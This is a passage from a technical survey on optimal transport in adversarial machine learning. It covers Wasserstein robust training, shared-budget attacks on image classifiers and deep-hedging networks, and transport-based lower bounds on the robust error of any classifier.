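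worst-case loss = minimum over λ ≥ 0 of [ λεᵖ + average over i of maximum over x′ of ( L(θ, x′, yᵢ) − λ d(xᵢ, x′)ᵖ ) ]

λ sets the penalty for moving an example. Once λ is fixed, the attacker can treat each example separately, looking for the perturbation that maximizes the loss minus this penalty, because the shared budget links the examples only through λ.

In the three-point example, with order 1 and an average budget of 4/3, let the loss be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The best λ is 1/4, which gives penalties of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for flipping the three points. Each flip raises the loss by 1, so the first two bring net gains of 0.75 and 0.5, and the third breaks even. The attacker therefore does equally well by moving all, some or none of the third point's weight, which makes a split possible. The formula gives 1/4 × 4/3 + (0.75 + 0.5 + 0)/3 = 0.75, the same share as before.

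The attacker does not need a transport solver, even though transport defines the budget. In WDRO the attacker chooses the destinations, and any number of examples may move to the same one. Only the row sums of the transport plan are fixed, so the attacker can solve each row separately. *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences* (Birrell and Shen, 2026) describes the inner maximum as generating an adversarial sample paired with its original. WDRO thus keeps the pairing of ordinary adversarial training but changes how far each example may move.

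Birrell and Shen's version of the dual covers many other ground costs. One of them, a soft version of the usual budget, is zero for movement up to ε and grows beyond it. An example can then move farther than ε, but only if a perturbation just outside that limit is especially damaging.

They also bounded the difference between the worst-case loss a learner can achieve on n training examples and on the full population. If losses lie between 0 and 1, the probability that the difference exceeds a complexity term by more than s is at most exp(−2ns²) in each direction. With 50,000 examples and s = 0.01, this bound is about 0.00005. The complexity term depends on how varied the model's possible loss functions are, and the guarantee is useful only if that term is small.

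### Fixing the price instead of the budget

Sinha and colleagues turned the dual into a training method by choosing λ in advance and keeping it fixed. Each training step has three parts:

1. Pick a training example and start from the clean input.
2. Take several gradient steps uphill on the loss minus λ times the cost of the move.
3. Update the model to reduce the loss at the point reached.

Replacing PGD's hard boundary with a penalty can make the attacker's problem much easier. Suppose the slope of the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance, and the penalty is λ times half the squared distance. The loss can then curve upwards by at most L, while subtracting the penalty curves the attacker's objective downwards by λ. If λ is larger than L, the objective has a single peak, which gradient steps approach quickly.

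Sinha and colleagues therefore proved that, with a large enough penalty on perturbing examples, training converges at the usual rate for smooth problems and the attack cannot get stuck at a suboptimal local maximum. Their method took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about as long as other adversarial training.

The dual also gives a certificate, which is an upper bound on the average loss under every shift within the budget, including shifts that no known attack would find. The worst-case loss is the minimum of the dual formula over all values of its multiplier, so a developer can compute a bound after training by evaluating the formula at any one value.

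These guarantees apply only to small or moderate budgets because they rely on a high penalty for perturbing examples, which keeps perturbations short. They also require a smooth network. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), whose response has a sharp corner. Sinha and colleagues proved that finding the worst perturbation for such networks is NP-hard, and recommended smooth alternatives to ReLUs.

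Bai, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks* that a fixed penalty per unit of distance also doesn't correspond to a fixed budget. In the three-point example, a penalty of 0.3 makes it worthwhile for the attacker to flip the first two points, at an average distance of 1 across all three points. If training doubles the distances to 2, 4 and 8, the same penalty makes only the first flip worthwhile, and the average distance falls to 2/3. The developer therefore trains against a different attack strength than intended, and that strength changes as the model improves.

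### Giving the budget to the most sensitive examples

Bai and colleagues keep the budget fixed and approximate the attack for small ε. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss at example i, and let ‖gᵢ‖ be the loss increase per unit of movement in the best direction. At order 2, the best small attack moves example i by

ε · ‖gᵢ‖ / Υ, where Υ is the root mean square of all the ‖gᵢ‖

To a first approximation, this raises the average loss by ε · Υ. An attacker with separate budgets would move every example by ε and raise the loss by ε times the ordinary mean of the ‖gᵢ‖. The gain from sharing is therefore ε times the difference between the root mean square and the mean, which is zero if all the sensitivities are equal. If three examples have sensitivities of 1, 2 and 6, the mean is 3 and the root mean square is about 3.70, so a small attack raises the loss by 23% more when the budget is shared. With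 the shared budget, the examples move by 0.27ε, 0.54ε and 1.62ε.

He, Sutter and Gonon (2025), in *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging*, give the same rule for other finite orders p above 1, with distances proportional to ‖gᵢ‖ raised to the power 1/(p − 1). As p grows, this power approaches zero and every distance approaches ε. They also prove that when the loss has no sudden jumps, an attacker who never splits an example does almost as well as one who can, and the gap between them shrinks faster than ε. This result does not apply to the three-point example because its loss jumps from 0 to 1.

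For linear regression with squared error, Stefansson and colleagues proved that WDRO with any order from 2 to infinity and any budget size is exactly equivalent to ordinary adversarial regression in which each example has its own budget tᵢ and the attacker chooses the tᵢ subject to one shared limit. Suppose a model has prediction errors of 0 and 2 on two examples, and each unit of movement adds 1 to an error. With ε = 1 for each example, the attacker raises the errors to 1 and 3, for a mean squared error of 5. With a shared budget of order 2, the attacker uses the whole budget to move the second example by 1.41, which raises the mean squared error to 5.83.

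At orders below 2, splitting the weight makes the worst squared error infinite, so the problem becomes meaningless. At order 1, for example, the attacker can move a fraction w of the weight a distance of ε/w. This always uses ε of the budget, but its contribution to the squared error grows like ε²/w, which has no limit as w shrinks.

### How far does accuracy fall?

Like the three-point example, Le and colleagues' attack on classifiers first finds destinations and then divides the budget among them. For each correctly classified image, the attack picks the most plausible wrong labels, three of them for CIFAR-10, and takes up to 16 steps of ε/4 towards each. When the predicted label changes, the attack repeatedly halves the interval between the last correctly classified point and the first misclassified one, to find a misclassified image as close to the original as possible. The second stage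 solves the linear programme that divides the budget among these destinations. Other attacks can also supply the destinations.

The researchers tested 18 models: ten for CIFAR-10, four for CIFAR-100 and four for ImageNet. The CIFAR budget was 8/255. One CIFAR-10 model, a small network that classifies 84.59% of clean images correctly, shows the effect of the order. In the table, W-PGD is an earlier version of PGD for shared budgets, and the numbers are percentages of test images still classified correctly.

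| Attack | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| W-PGD, one destination per image | – | 46.71 | – |
| Two-stage attack, destinations from W-PGD | 18.39 | 31.42 | 62.28 |
| Two-stage attack, destinations from AutoAttack | 18.93 | 34.96 | 55.54 |
| Two-stage attack, own search | 12.89 | 25.19 | 58.54 |

Sharing the budget at order 2 more than halves the accuracy under the strongest ordinary attack, from 55.54% to 25.19%. The most robust models also lose accuracy. The largest CIFAR-10 network tested fell from 73.82% at order infinity to 42.57% at order 2 and 28.53% at order 1. These figures are all upper limits on the true robust accuracy, since a better search could find closer errors.

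The first attack sends each image to one place, while the second can split an image's weight. Splitting explains almost none of the 15-point difference between 46.71% and 31.42%, because an optimal plan splits at most one image, and one image out of 10,000 accounts for at most 0.01 percentage points. The rest must come from other advantages.

The two-stage attack can leave an image unchanged when moving it would not help, and use that part of the budget on another image. It also had more candidates to choose from, because it used W-PGD's results at both the stated budget and four times that budget, plus closer points found by interval halving. In a separate comparison, interval halving alone lowered average accuracy by 3 to 20 percentage points at orders 1 and 2, depending on the dataset and the attack that supplied the destinations. Le and colleagues did not compare the two methods with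 identical candidates, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from distributing the budget better.

At order infinity, the attacker cannot shift budget from one example to another. The two-stage attack and the one-destination attack differed by at most 0.06 percentage points wherever the researchers ran both. AutoAttack was the most effective source of destinations at this order, but it took 104 minutes on the small CIFAR-10 model, compared with 4 minutes for Le and colleagues' own search.

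### A lower loss can mean more errors

The dual works with any loss. Researchers normally use a differentiable one, such as cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Such a loss is a surrogate for the error rate, and a model with a lower surrogate loss than another can still have a higher error rate.

Suppose two classifiers for a two-class problem have outputs that no allowed attack can change. The first gives the correct label a probability of 51% on every example. It is always right, and its average cross-entropy is 0.67. The second gives the correct label 49% on nine tenths of the examples and 99% on the rest. It is wrong on nine tenths of the examples, but its average cross-entropy is 0.64. A developer who chose the model with the lower worst-case loss would pick the second.

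Le and colleagues proved that many losses have this problem. The worst-case loss is certain to rank models by robust accuracy only if, for each label, the loss has one value for all correct answers and a higher value for all wrong ones, and the difference between the two is the same for every label. Cross-entropy and the other losses in common use don't meet this condition. For these losses, at any positive budget, there are datasets on which a model with almost 100% robust error has a lower worst-case loss than a model with no robust error. The result holds at every order, so ordinary adversarial training has the same weakness.

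The proof relies on freely constructed classifiers, so it doesn't show how often trained networks are ranked wrongly. On the CIFAR-10 test set, Le and colleagues compared the small network from the table with eight others. One had both higher accuracy under attack and higher worst-case cross-entropy, at all three orders. They could produce such a reversal for every pair by choosing a single suitable image, but a benchmark would never consist of one image. The practical lesson for measuring robustness is to use the surrogate loss to search for perturbations and then count errors when dividing the budget, as the two-stage attack does.

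An attacker who follows the cross-entropy gradient may also use shared budget on images the model already gets wrong, because cross-entropy keeps rising as a wrong answer becomes more confident. Bai and colleagues avoid this with a loss that is zero for every misclassified image, so those images have no gradient and receive no more budget. Training needs a gradient on those images, so they use this loss only for the attack and update the model with cross-entropy.

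### A spread of perturbations for each example

WDRO usually sends each example to one place. Sinkhorn distributionally robust optimisation uses the entropy penalty from regularised transport to spread each example's weight over many perturbations. Wang (2025), in *Iterative Sampling Methods for Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization*, studies a version with a fixed price λ. The attacker gives each possible perturbation x′ of example xᵢ a weight proportional to

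exp( ( L(θ, x′, yᵢ) − ½λ‖xᵢ − x′‖² ) / (λη) )

Perturbations that produce a high loss with a short move receive the most weight. If the loss rises at a constant slope g, the weights form a bell curve with variance η in every direction, centred at xᵢ + g/λ, which is where the WDRO attacker would put the point. As η shrinks, the curve narrows to that point.

Despite its name, this method doesn't need the Sinkhorn algorithm, because the column sums are unconstrained and the formula solves each row directly. The hard part is drawing samples from the spread. Wang uses Langevin dynamics, which repeatedly moves a sample slightly uphill on the loss, slightly back towards the clean example, and slightly in a random direction, with the size of the random movement depending on η. Without the random movement, these are the gradient steps that Sinha and colleagues use.

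The random noise lets the attack escape minor peaks, so Wang can prove convergence without a penalty large enough to leave only one peak. The proof covers, for example, any smooth loss with a bounded range, but convergence may be extremely slow. The constant that governs the speed contains the factor exp(−4B/(λη)), where B is the range of the loss. With λ = 20 and η = 0.1, Wang's settings for producing sample images, a range of 5 makes this factor about 0.00005.

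Wang's faster algorithm keeps a perturbation for each training example and updates it by one step whenever the example comes up, instead of starting again from the clean image. Its convergence proof assumes infinitely many samples per example, but the experiments used a limited number.

In those December 2025 experiments, Wang trained small networks on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and attacked them with perturbations limited in ℓ2 norm. On MNIST, the Sinkhorn method made fewer errors than WDRO at every attack size. A setting of η = 0.1 worked best against small perturbations and η = 1 against large ones. On CIFAR-10, η = 0.01 improved on WDRO, but with η = 1 clean accuracy fell to 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes. If colour values run from 0 to 1, a bell curve with η = 1 has a standard deviation equal to the entire range, which would obscure most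 of a photograph. The spread therefore needs careful tuning, and the evidence that it helps comes from small networks.

### Training image classifiers against a shared budget

A shared budget is hard to apply in batches, because how far to perturb one image depends on the sensitivity of all the others, and these sensitivities change after every update. Bai and colleagues estimate the overall sensitivity Υ from a random tenth of the training set at the start of each batch and smooth the estimates over time. Each batch then gets a budget of ε · Υ_B/Υ, where Υ_B is the batch's own sensitivity, so a batch that is 50% more sensitive than the whole dataset gets 50% more budget. If the model didn't change between batches, the batch attacks would together form a valid attack on the whole dataset.

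They applied the method to five CIFAR-10 classifiers that already resisted ordinary attacks. They either reset the last layer or added a little noise to all the parameters, then trained for up to 20 more passes through the data. Their training loss extends TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training that adds a penalty when the model's outputs for a clean image and its attacked copy differ. The shared budget was 8/255 at order 2.

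The extra training improved accuracy under shared-budget attacks and left robustness to ordinary attacks about the same. The gains were smaller for models already trained on 20 to 100 million synthetic images, although some of these still improved when Bai and colleagues used only the original CIFAR-10 data. They measured the gains with W-PGD, which sends each image to one destination. The two-stage attack later exposed many errors that W-PGD missed, so a stronger test might change the size of the gains.

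### Training hedging strategies

A shared budget suits deep hedging, a method used in finance. A bank that sells an option owes the buyer a payment that depends on future prices, and it trades the underlying shares to offset this risk. Deep hedging trains a neural network to make these trades, using thousands of simulated price paths. Nobody alters the paths one at a time, but the real market may behave differently from the simulation, and a shift in the whole distribution of paths describes that difference well.

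He and colleagues attacked a network trained on paths from the Heston model, a standard simulation in which volatility varies randomly. They measured loss by conditional value at risk, the average over a chosen share of the worst outcomes, and the distance between two paths by the largest price difference at any date. Without an attack, the loss was 1.928. An attack with a shared budget of 0.1 raised it to 2.447, and one with a budget of 0.5 raised it to 8.07. The strongest attack stored the size and direction of each path's perturbation separately. A simpler attack that updated the path directly raised the loss to only 7.54 at a budget of 0.5.

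They then trained networks on both clean and attacked paths. The benefit was largest when data was scarce. With 5,000 training paths, adversarial training reduced the mean loss on a million new paths from 6.21 to 2.86, and the loss of the worst training run from 10.62 to 3.60. With 100,000 paths, all methods reached about 1.95. This suggests that the attack mainly prevents the network from relying on chance features of a small sample. Changing the simulation's parameters by up to 10% gave similar results.

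There is less evidence from real markets. He and colleagues trained strategies on simulations fitted to five large American companies and tested each one on real prices from 9 March 2020, during the market's reaction to the pandemic. When the simulation had fixed parameters, adversarial training improved the result for all five companies, for example from −4.341 to −0.564 for Microsoft. When the simulation varied its parameters, adversarial training improved the result for three companies and made it slightly worse for two. Each figure comes from a single price path.

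*Adversarial Training for Deep Hedging in Nonstationary Markets* (Schneider, Looser and colleagues, 2026) adds a second budget that lets the attacker change how much each path counts. This reweighting changes the row sums of the coupling, which transport alone keeps fixed. With transport, the attacker exploits paths where a small price change is costly, while reweighting lets it exploit paths where the strategy already does badly. For example, reweighting can make a market crash that is rare in the training data more frequent without changing its prices.

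One experiment tested the two budgets on simulated markets that drift over time, with training on early periods and testing on later ones. In the test period furthest from training, conditional value at risk was 8.99 with ordinary training, 8.13 with reweighting alone, 7.81 with transport alone and 7.27 with both. Transport alone reduced the risk by 13.1% and the combination by 19.2%, while average profit barely changed. Giving recent paths more weight from the start lowered the combined figure to 7.22.

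In a second test, Schneider and colleagues fitted simulations to share prices from successive periods, again for five companies and with two ways of generating training data. The combined method had lower risk than ordinary training in six of the ten comparisons, the same risk in three and higher risk in one. All these hedging results use training without an attack as the baseline, so they show that a shared-budget attack is useful, but not how much of the benefit comes from sharing the budget instead of giving each path its own.

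## Which examples of different classes would an ideal attacker bring together?

If an attacker can turn a cat and a dog into the same image, no model can label both correctly. This is true even of a better model that avoids the mistakes an attack on another model would exploit. Counting how many such pairs an attacker can form gives the lowest robust error (the share of examples misclassified under attack) that any classifier could achieve on a dataset.

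The coupling here matches clean examples of one class with clean examples of another, and each example has its own budget of ε.

### Pairs that can collide

An attacker who can move each example by up to ε can make two examples meet at their midpoint if they are at most 2ε apart. The conflict graph has a line between every two examples that can meet and have different labels. A matching is a set of these lines in which no two share an example. The attacker can make every matched pair meet, and the classifier then gets at least one example in each pair wrong. No example belongs to two pairs, so these errors are on different examples. If there are n equally weighted examples and the largest matching has M pairs, every classifier has a robust error of at least M/n.

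With two classes, some classifier achieves exactly this error. By the König–Egerváry theorem, when all lines run between two groups, the number of lines in the largest matching equals the smallest number of points that together touch every line. A classifier can therefore give up on M points that touch every line. None of the remaining points conflict, so the region within ε of the remaining class A points doesn't overlap the region within ε of the remaining class B points. The classifier can answer A throughout the first region and B throughout the second, and no allowed attack will make it fail on a remaining point. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal proved a general version, which also covers continuous distributions, in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*.

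Take four equally weighted points, with class A at 0 and 3 and class B at 1 and 10.

| ε | Pairs that can meet | Largest matching | Minimum error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | None | 0 pairs | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 and 1 | 1 pair | 1/4 |
| 1 | 0 and 1, 3 and 1 | 1 pair | 1/4 |
| 3.5 | 0 and 1, 3 and 1, 3 and 10 | 2 pairs | 1/2 |

Doubling the budget from 0.5 to 1 creates a second conflict but doesn't raise the minimum error. The point at 1 now conflicts with both A points, but it can be matched only once. A classifier that answers A below 6 and B above 6 misclassifies that point and classifies the other three correctly under any allowed attack. Three of the four examples have a conflict, so counting them would overstate the minimum error.

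### The matching as a transport cost

To turn this into optimal transport, set the ground cost to 0 for two points at most 2ε apart and to 1 for points further apart. Let D be the lowest transport cost between the two classes. Pydi and Jog give a short proof in *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* that, when the classes are equally likely,

minimum robust error = ½ (1 − D)

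In the four-point example with ε = 1, one pair has a transport cost of 0 and the other has a transport cost of 1. Each pair accounts for half of each class's weight, so D is 1/2 and the minimum error is 1/4. With no attacker, ε is zero and D measures how much the two class distributions differ. The formula then gives the Bayes error, the lowest error possible on clean data.

This ground cost ignores how far apart two points are once they are too far apart to meet. An ordinary Wasserstein distance counts all of that distance, so it gives much weaker bounds. For any order p of at least 1, Pydi and Jog derive

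minimum robust error ≥ ½ (1 − (Wₚ / 2ε)ᵖ)

where Wₚ is the Wasserstein distance between the classes. In the example, W₁ is the average of 1 and 7, which is 4. With ε = 3.5 the bound is about 0.21, although the true minimum is 0.5. With ε = 1 it is negative and therefore useless. Pydi and Jog say that such bounds are often too loose to use in practice.

Classes of different sizes need partial transport, which may leave some of the weight unmatched. Kim and Kwon show that for two classes the attacker's problem is

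maximise Σᵢⱼ (1 − cᵢⱼ) Pᵢⱼ, with row and column sums no larger than the weights of the examples

Here cᵢⱼ is the lowest total cost of moving examples i and j to the same point. Each unit of weight matched between them gains the attacker one unit of error, minus cᵢⱼ. With a fixed budget, cᵢⱼ is zero for pairs that can meet and infinite for the rest, so the attacker again matches as much weight as possible. If 90% of the examples are cats and 10% are dogs, the attacker can match at most 10% of the weight. That makes sense, because a classifier that always answers "cat" is wrong only 10% of the time.

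The same formula works when movement is penalized instead of limited. Suppose the penalty for moving a point is the squared distance divided by ε, with ε = 1. In the four-point example, 0 and 1 can meet halfway for a total penalty of 1/2. Since the pair has a weight of 1/4, the attacker gains 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8. Bringing 1 and 3 together would incur a penalty of 2, which is more than the attacker would gain from the error.

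### When the best classifier depends on the budget

Bhagoji and colleagues also solved the problem for two Gaussian classes with the same spread and means μ and −μ. The best attack shifts each class as a whole towards the other, and the best defence is a linear classifier. In one dimension, with means of 2 and −2 and a standard deviation of 1, the lowest possible error without an attack is 2.3%. An attacker with ε = 1 can move the means to 1 and −1, which raises the lowest possible error to 15.9%.

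With many features, the best classifier can change with the budget. Suppose an input has one strong feature with class means of ±2 and twelve weak ones with class means of ±0.5, each with independent noise of standard deviation 1. An attacker that can change every feature by up to 0.5 can make the two classes identical in all the weak features.

| Classifier | Error on clean data | Error under attack |
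|---|---|---|
| Best for clean data (uses all features) | 0.4% | 12.8% |
| Best under attack (uses only the strong feature) | 2.3% | 6.7% |

No classifier has the lowest error in both columns. The weak features reduce error on clean data but increase it under attack. This trade-off between clean and robust accuracy remains even with unlimited data and a perfect training algorithm.

### Three classes can meet in two ways

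With three or more classes, an attacker may be able to bring together any two examples in a group but not the whole group at once. For example, suppose three equally weighted points from different classes are at the corners of a triangle with sides of length 1. The attacker can bring any two of them together once ε reaches 0.5, but can bring all three together only once ε reaches about 0.577, the distance from each corner to the centre.

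If ε lies between these values, the attacker can split each point's weight equally between the midpoints of the two sides it touches. Each midpoint then receives equal weight from two classes, so a classifier gets at most half of it right, and the minimum error is at least 1/2. A randomised classifier achieves an error of 1/2 by choosing at random between the two possible labels wherever two points could both have moved. A deterministic classifier, which always gives the same answer to the same input, has an error of 2/3 because the attacker can move any two of the points to the same place, so it can classify only one of the three correctly under attack.

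Once ε reaches 0.577, the attacker can move all three points to the centre. Any classifier, randomised or not, then gets at most a third of the weight right, so the minimum error is 2/3.

If the weights are unequal and only pairs can meet, the minimum error is 1/2 or 1 minus the largest weight, whichever is smaller. If all three can meet, it is always 1 minus the largest weight. The common meeting point therefore makes no difference when one class has at least half of the weight. With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the minimum error is 0.4 either way, which a classifier achieves by always predicting the most common class.

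*The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification* (García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim, 2022) generalises the two-class theory to any number of classes. Multimarginal transport replaces the two-way table with one that has an axis for each class. In one version of the problem, each cell holds the weight that a group of examples, with at most one from each class, sends to a shared meeting point. At any location, a classifier does best by choosing the class with the most weight there. For a fixed budget, the attacker therefore arranges the examples so that these largest weights, summed over all locations, are as small as possible. This minimum sum is the highest robust accuracy that any classifier can achieve.

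Bringing more classes together is not always better for the attacker, as García Trillos and colleagues point out. Suppose there are six equally weighted examples, two from each of three classes. The attacker can bring A1, B1 and C1 together, and the only other possible matches are A1 with B2, B1 with C2, and C1 with A2. If the attacker brings A1, B1 and C1 together, the other three examples are left unmatched, and a classifier can get four of the six right. Using the three pairs instead limits the classifier to three.

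### Why more classes cost more

Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification*, write the classifier's side of the problem as a linear programme. Let pᵥ be the weight of example v, and let qᵥ be the probability that the classifier answers it correctly under the worst allowed attack. The best robust accuracy is

maximise Σᵥ pᵥ qᵥ, with every qᵥ ≥ 0 and with the qᵥ in each group that can meet adding up to at most 1

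The last condition holds because the attacker can give every example in such a group the same altered input, and the probabilities of the different answers to one input can't add up to more than 1. When only pairs can meet in the triangle, qᵥ = 1/2 is best for every point. If the classifier must be deterministic, every qᵥ has to be 0 or 1, and finding the best set of examples to protect becomes NP-hard. This difficulty disappears with two classes, because a deterministic classifier can then do as well as any randomised one.

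The linear programme is hard to solve because it has so many conditions. With 5,000 training images in each class, CIFAR-10 contains about 1.1 billion pairs of images from different classes, 15 trillion groups of three, and about 10³⁷ groups of all sizes. García Trillos and colleagues warned in 2022 that general-purpose multimarginal solvers may require too much computation beyond four classes.

Small budgets help because most of these groups can't meet. In *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds*, García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues (2024) list the groups that can meet step by step, starting with single examples. A group can meet only if every smaller group inside it can, so one impossible pair rules out every larger group that contains it. But a group may be unable to meet even if every smaller group inside it can. In the triangle with ε = 0.55,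 for example, every pair can meet but the three points together can't.

The next step is to ignore meetings of more than L classes, where L is a chosen number. This limits the attacker, so the result is still a valid lower bound on the error of any classifier. Dai and colleagues show that this limit is equivalent to giving the classifier, with each input, a list of L classes that includes the right one. The attacker chooses the other classes.

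The 2024 paper also limits how much this truncation can weaken the bound. Let wₖ be the total weight that each participating class sends to meetings of exactly k classes in the best attack, added up over all such meetings. Ignoring meetings of more than L classes then lowers the error bound by at most

Σ over k > L of (k/L − 1) wₖ

In the triangle with a common meeting point, each class sends a weight of 1/3 to the centre. Limiting the attacker to pairs can lower the bound by at most (3/2 − 1) × 1/3 = 1/6, and here it drops by the full 1/6, from 2/3 to 1/2.

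On real images the loss seems to be much smaller. Dai and colleagues computed bounds for the whole CIFAR-10 training set with an ℓ2 budget of 3. They found 3 million groups of three and 10 million groups of four that could meet, but including these groups did not change the bound computed from pairs. In smaller experiments with three classes, groups of three made a difference only when the minimum error exceeded about 0.4.

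They also checked the truncated bounds against an upper bound on the minimum error. A deterministic classifier can protect any set of examples that has no conflicts, so the minimum error is at most the fraction of examples outside such a set. The Caro–Wei theorem guarantees a conflict-free set with at least as many examples as the sum of 1/(d + 1) over all examples, where d is the number of conflicts an example has. In the four-point example with ε = 1, this sum is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1, or about 2.33. The set must therefore contain at least three points, and the minimum error is at most 1/4. Dai and colleagues used a weighted version of this theorem. Their upper and lower bounds nearly agreed for small budgets but diverged quickly from about 3 on MNIST and 4.5 on CIFAR-10.

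Finding the minimum error for each pair of classes separately and then combining the results takes less computation. This method works at larger budgets, but its bounds are much looser. García Trillos and colleagues (2024) offer a version of the Sinkhorn algorithm as an approximate alternative to linear programming.

### Trained models are far from the limit

To compute the bound for two classes, Bhagoji and colleagues measured the distance between every image of one class and every image of the other, replaced each distance with 0 or 1 depending on whether it was at most 2ε, and ran a standard matching algorithm. They used 2,000 training images per class and compared the results with networks trained and attacked with PGD on the same data.

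The trained networks made more errors than the minimum even at budgets where training worked. Training stopped converging once the ℓ2 budget reached about 3.8 for threes and sevens from MNIST, and 1.5 for cats and horses from CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 classes were further apart, since reducing the best possible classifier to guessing took a much larger budget on them than on the MNIST classes. Overlap between the classes therefore can't explain why training failed at a smaller budget on CIFAR-10.

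The gap is larger with more classes. Dai and colleagues used TRADES to train a network on 1,000 images each of planes, birds and ships. At a budget where the minimum error was close to zero, the network's error was still around 60%, only slightly better than the 67% expected from guessing among three classes. Larger networks helped a little, but only at small budgets.

They also looked at the best certified models at the time. A certificate proves that no attack within the budget can change the model's answer, so these errors don't depend on the choice of attack.

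| Dataset | ℓ2 budget | Error of the best certified model | Minimum error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.52 | 27% | 0% |
| MNIST | 2.0 | 44% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 60% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 80% | 0% |

Some of this error may come from the certificates, since a method can fail to prove that a robust model is robust. But the result for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 2.0 also applies to the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, which changes an image by a Euclidean distance of at most 1.74. At that budget, no collision between training images forces a classifier to make errors, yet the most robust model on the main CIFAR-10 leaderboard misclassifies about a quarter of test images.

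The minimum is taken over every measurable classifier, which in practice means any rule for assigning labels to images, so a network with no robust error may be out of reach even when the minimum is zero. For example, when no two training images of different classes are within 2ε of each other, a rule that gives every input the label of the nearest training image has no robust error on the training set. But it may do badly on new images even without an attack. The bounds show which errors are unavoidable on the examples used to compute them, but not whether a network of practical size could avoid the rest or whether training would find such a network.

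### From a sample to the population

A finite sample can also miss collisions. Suppose two equally likely classes are both uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. No classifier can do better than guessing on new points, even without an attacker, so the minimum error is 1/2. But a sample of 100 points will almost certainly contain no exact duplicates, so if ε is small enough, an attacker can't bring any two of the points together, and the bound computed from the sample is zero.

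The minimum robust error on a sample is typically lower than the population minimum. For any fixed classifier, the average robust error over many samples equals its robust error on the population. But the sample minimum uses the best classifier for each sample, so its average can't be higher than the population minimum. A high bound on a large sample is therefore informative about the population, while a bound of zero is much less so.

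One way to avoid sampling is to assume the classes have a known shape, as in the bell-curve example. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) also derives explicit bounds from the geometry of each class's distribution in high dimensions.

In September 2026, Kim and Kwon developed a statistical theory of how the sample minimum relates to the population. Their first example shows a problem with the usual fixed budget. Three equally weighted points from different classes lie at (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), distance is the sum of the horizontal and vertical differences, and ε is 1. All three points can just reach (0, 0), so the minimum error is 2/3. If the third point moves left even slightly, it can no longer meet either of the others, and the minimum error drops to 1/3. A tiny difference between the sample and the population could therefore change the minimum error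 substantially, even with a huge sample.

Their main results, apart from the equivalence with partial transport, replace the fixed budget with a gradual penalty for movement. The penalty must be continuous and strictly convex, and it must grow faster than distance. One example is (distance/ε)ᵖ with p above 1, which approximates the fixed budget when p is large. They study the adversarial risk, which is the error minus the movement penalty, for the best classifier and the best attack.

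Their first central limit theorem describes how much the minimum risk varies between samples of n examples. Give each example a score g, which is the lowest value that an attack on it can achieve for the probability of a correct answer plus the cost of the attack. For large n, the sample risk is approximately normally distributed around its own average, with variance

Var(g) / n

The scores lie between 0 and 1, so their variance is at most 1/4. With 50,000 examples, the standard deviation of the risk is at most about 0.0022, regardless of the number of dimensions. But the theorem describes variation around the average risk for samples of that size, and this average may still be well below the population value.

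The second theorem is centred on a population value instead, but for a smoothed problem in which random noise blurs both the sample and the population. It also requires extreme examples to be rare enough. Because smoothing changes the quantity being estimated, the theorem doesn't directly give a confidence interval for the original risk.

Both theorems require the best set of scores to be unique. Kim and Kwon proved that it is unique for two classes if each has a probability density on a connected region and the best attack leaves some weight unmatched. If the attack matches everything, raising all the scores in one class by a constant and lowering those in the other by the same constant gives another optimal set, possibly with a different variance. For three or more classes, they proved that the best attack is unique under similar conditions, but they had to assume that the best set of scores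 is unique. As the sample grows, the best classifiers and attacks approach an optimal pair for the population, at least along a subsequence.

Kim and Kwon bounded the excess risk of the best classifier for a sample of n examples, which is how much worse it does on the population than the best possible classifier. In d dimensions, with d at least 3, their bound on the average excess risk shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d). With the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, halving the bound would take 2³⁰⁷² times as many images. Real images probably vary in far fewer ways, and Kim and Kwon also give a faster rate for data with a lower effective dimension. But with an effective dimension of 20, halving the bound would still take about a million times as many images.

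## Does matching a whole batch by optimal transport make better training perturbations?

The methods described so far use optimal transport to limit how far an attacker can move a dataset, or to determine how many errors an attacker can force. In 2019, Zhang and Wang used it to choose the training perturbations. Their method, feature scattering, perturbs a batch of images without using their labels, to increase the transport distance between the clean batch and the perturbed one. It then trains a classifier on the perturbed images.

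It is still unclear whether matching by optimal transport helps. On CIFAR-10, the method reached a robust accuracy of 70.5% under a 20-step PGD attack, compared with about 57% for versions with identity or uniform matching. Stronger attacks later reduced its accuracy to about 36%, which is worse than ordinary adversarial training. Nobody seems to have run those attacks on the versions with identity and uniform matching.

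### How feature scattering works

Let f(x) be the list of scores, called logits, that a classifier gives to the classes before it turns them into probabilities. For CIFAR-10 this is a list of ten numbers. Zhang and Wang use the logits as features and the cosine distance as the ground cost:

Cᵢⱼ = 1 − f(xᵢ) · f(x′ⱼ) / ( ‖f(xᵢ)‖ ‖f(x′ⱼ)‖ )

The distance is 0 if the two lists point in the same direction, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they point in opposite directions. Doubling every logit of an image does not change the distance. Zhang and Wang chose it because it has no extra setting to tune, and they expected other distances and other layers of the network to work too.

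The transport distance D is the lowest total cost of any coupling between the clean and perturbed images. The attack looks for perturbed images that make D large:

maximise over x′ⱼ within ε of xⱼ: [ the minimum over couplings P of Σᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ ]

Each training step works as follows:

1. Take a batch of 60 images and start each perturbed image at a random point within ε of its original.
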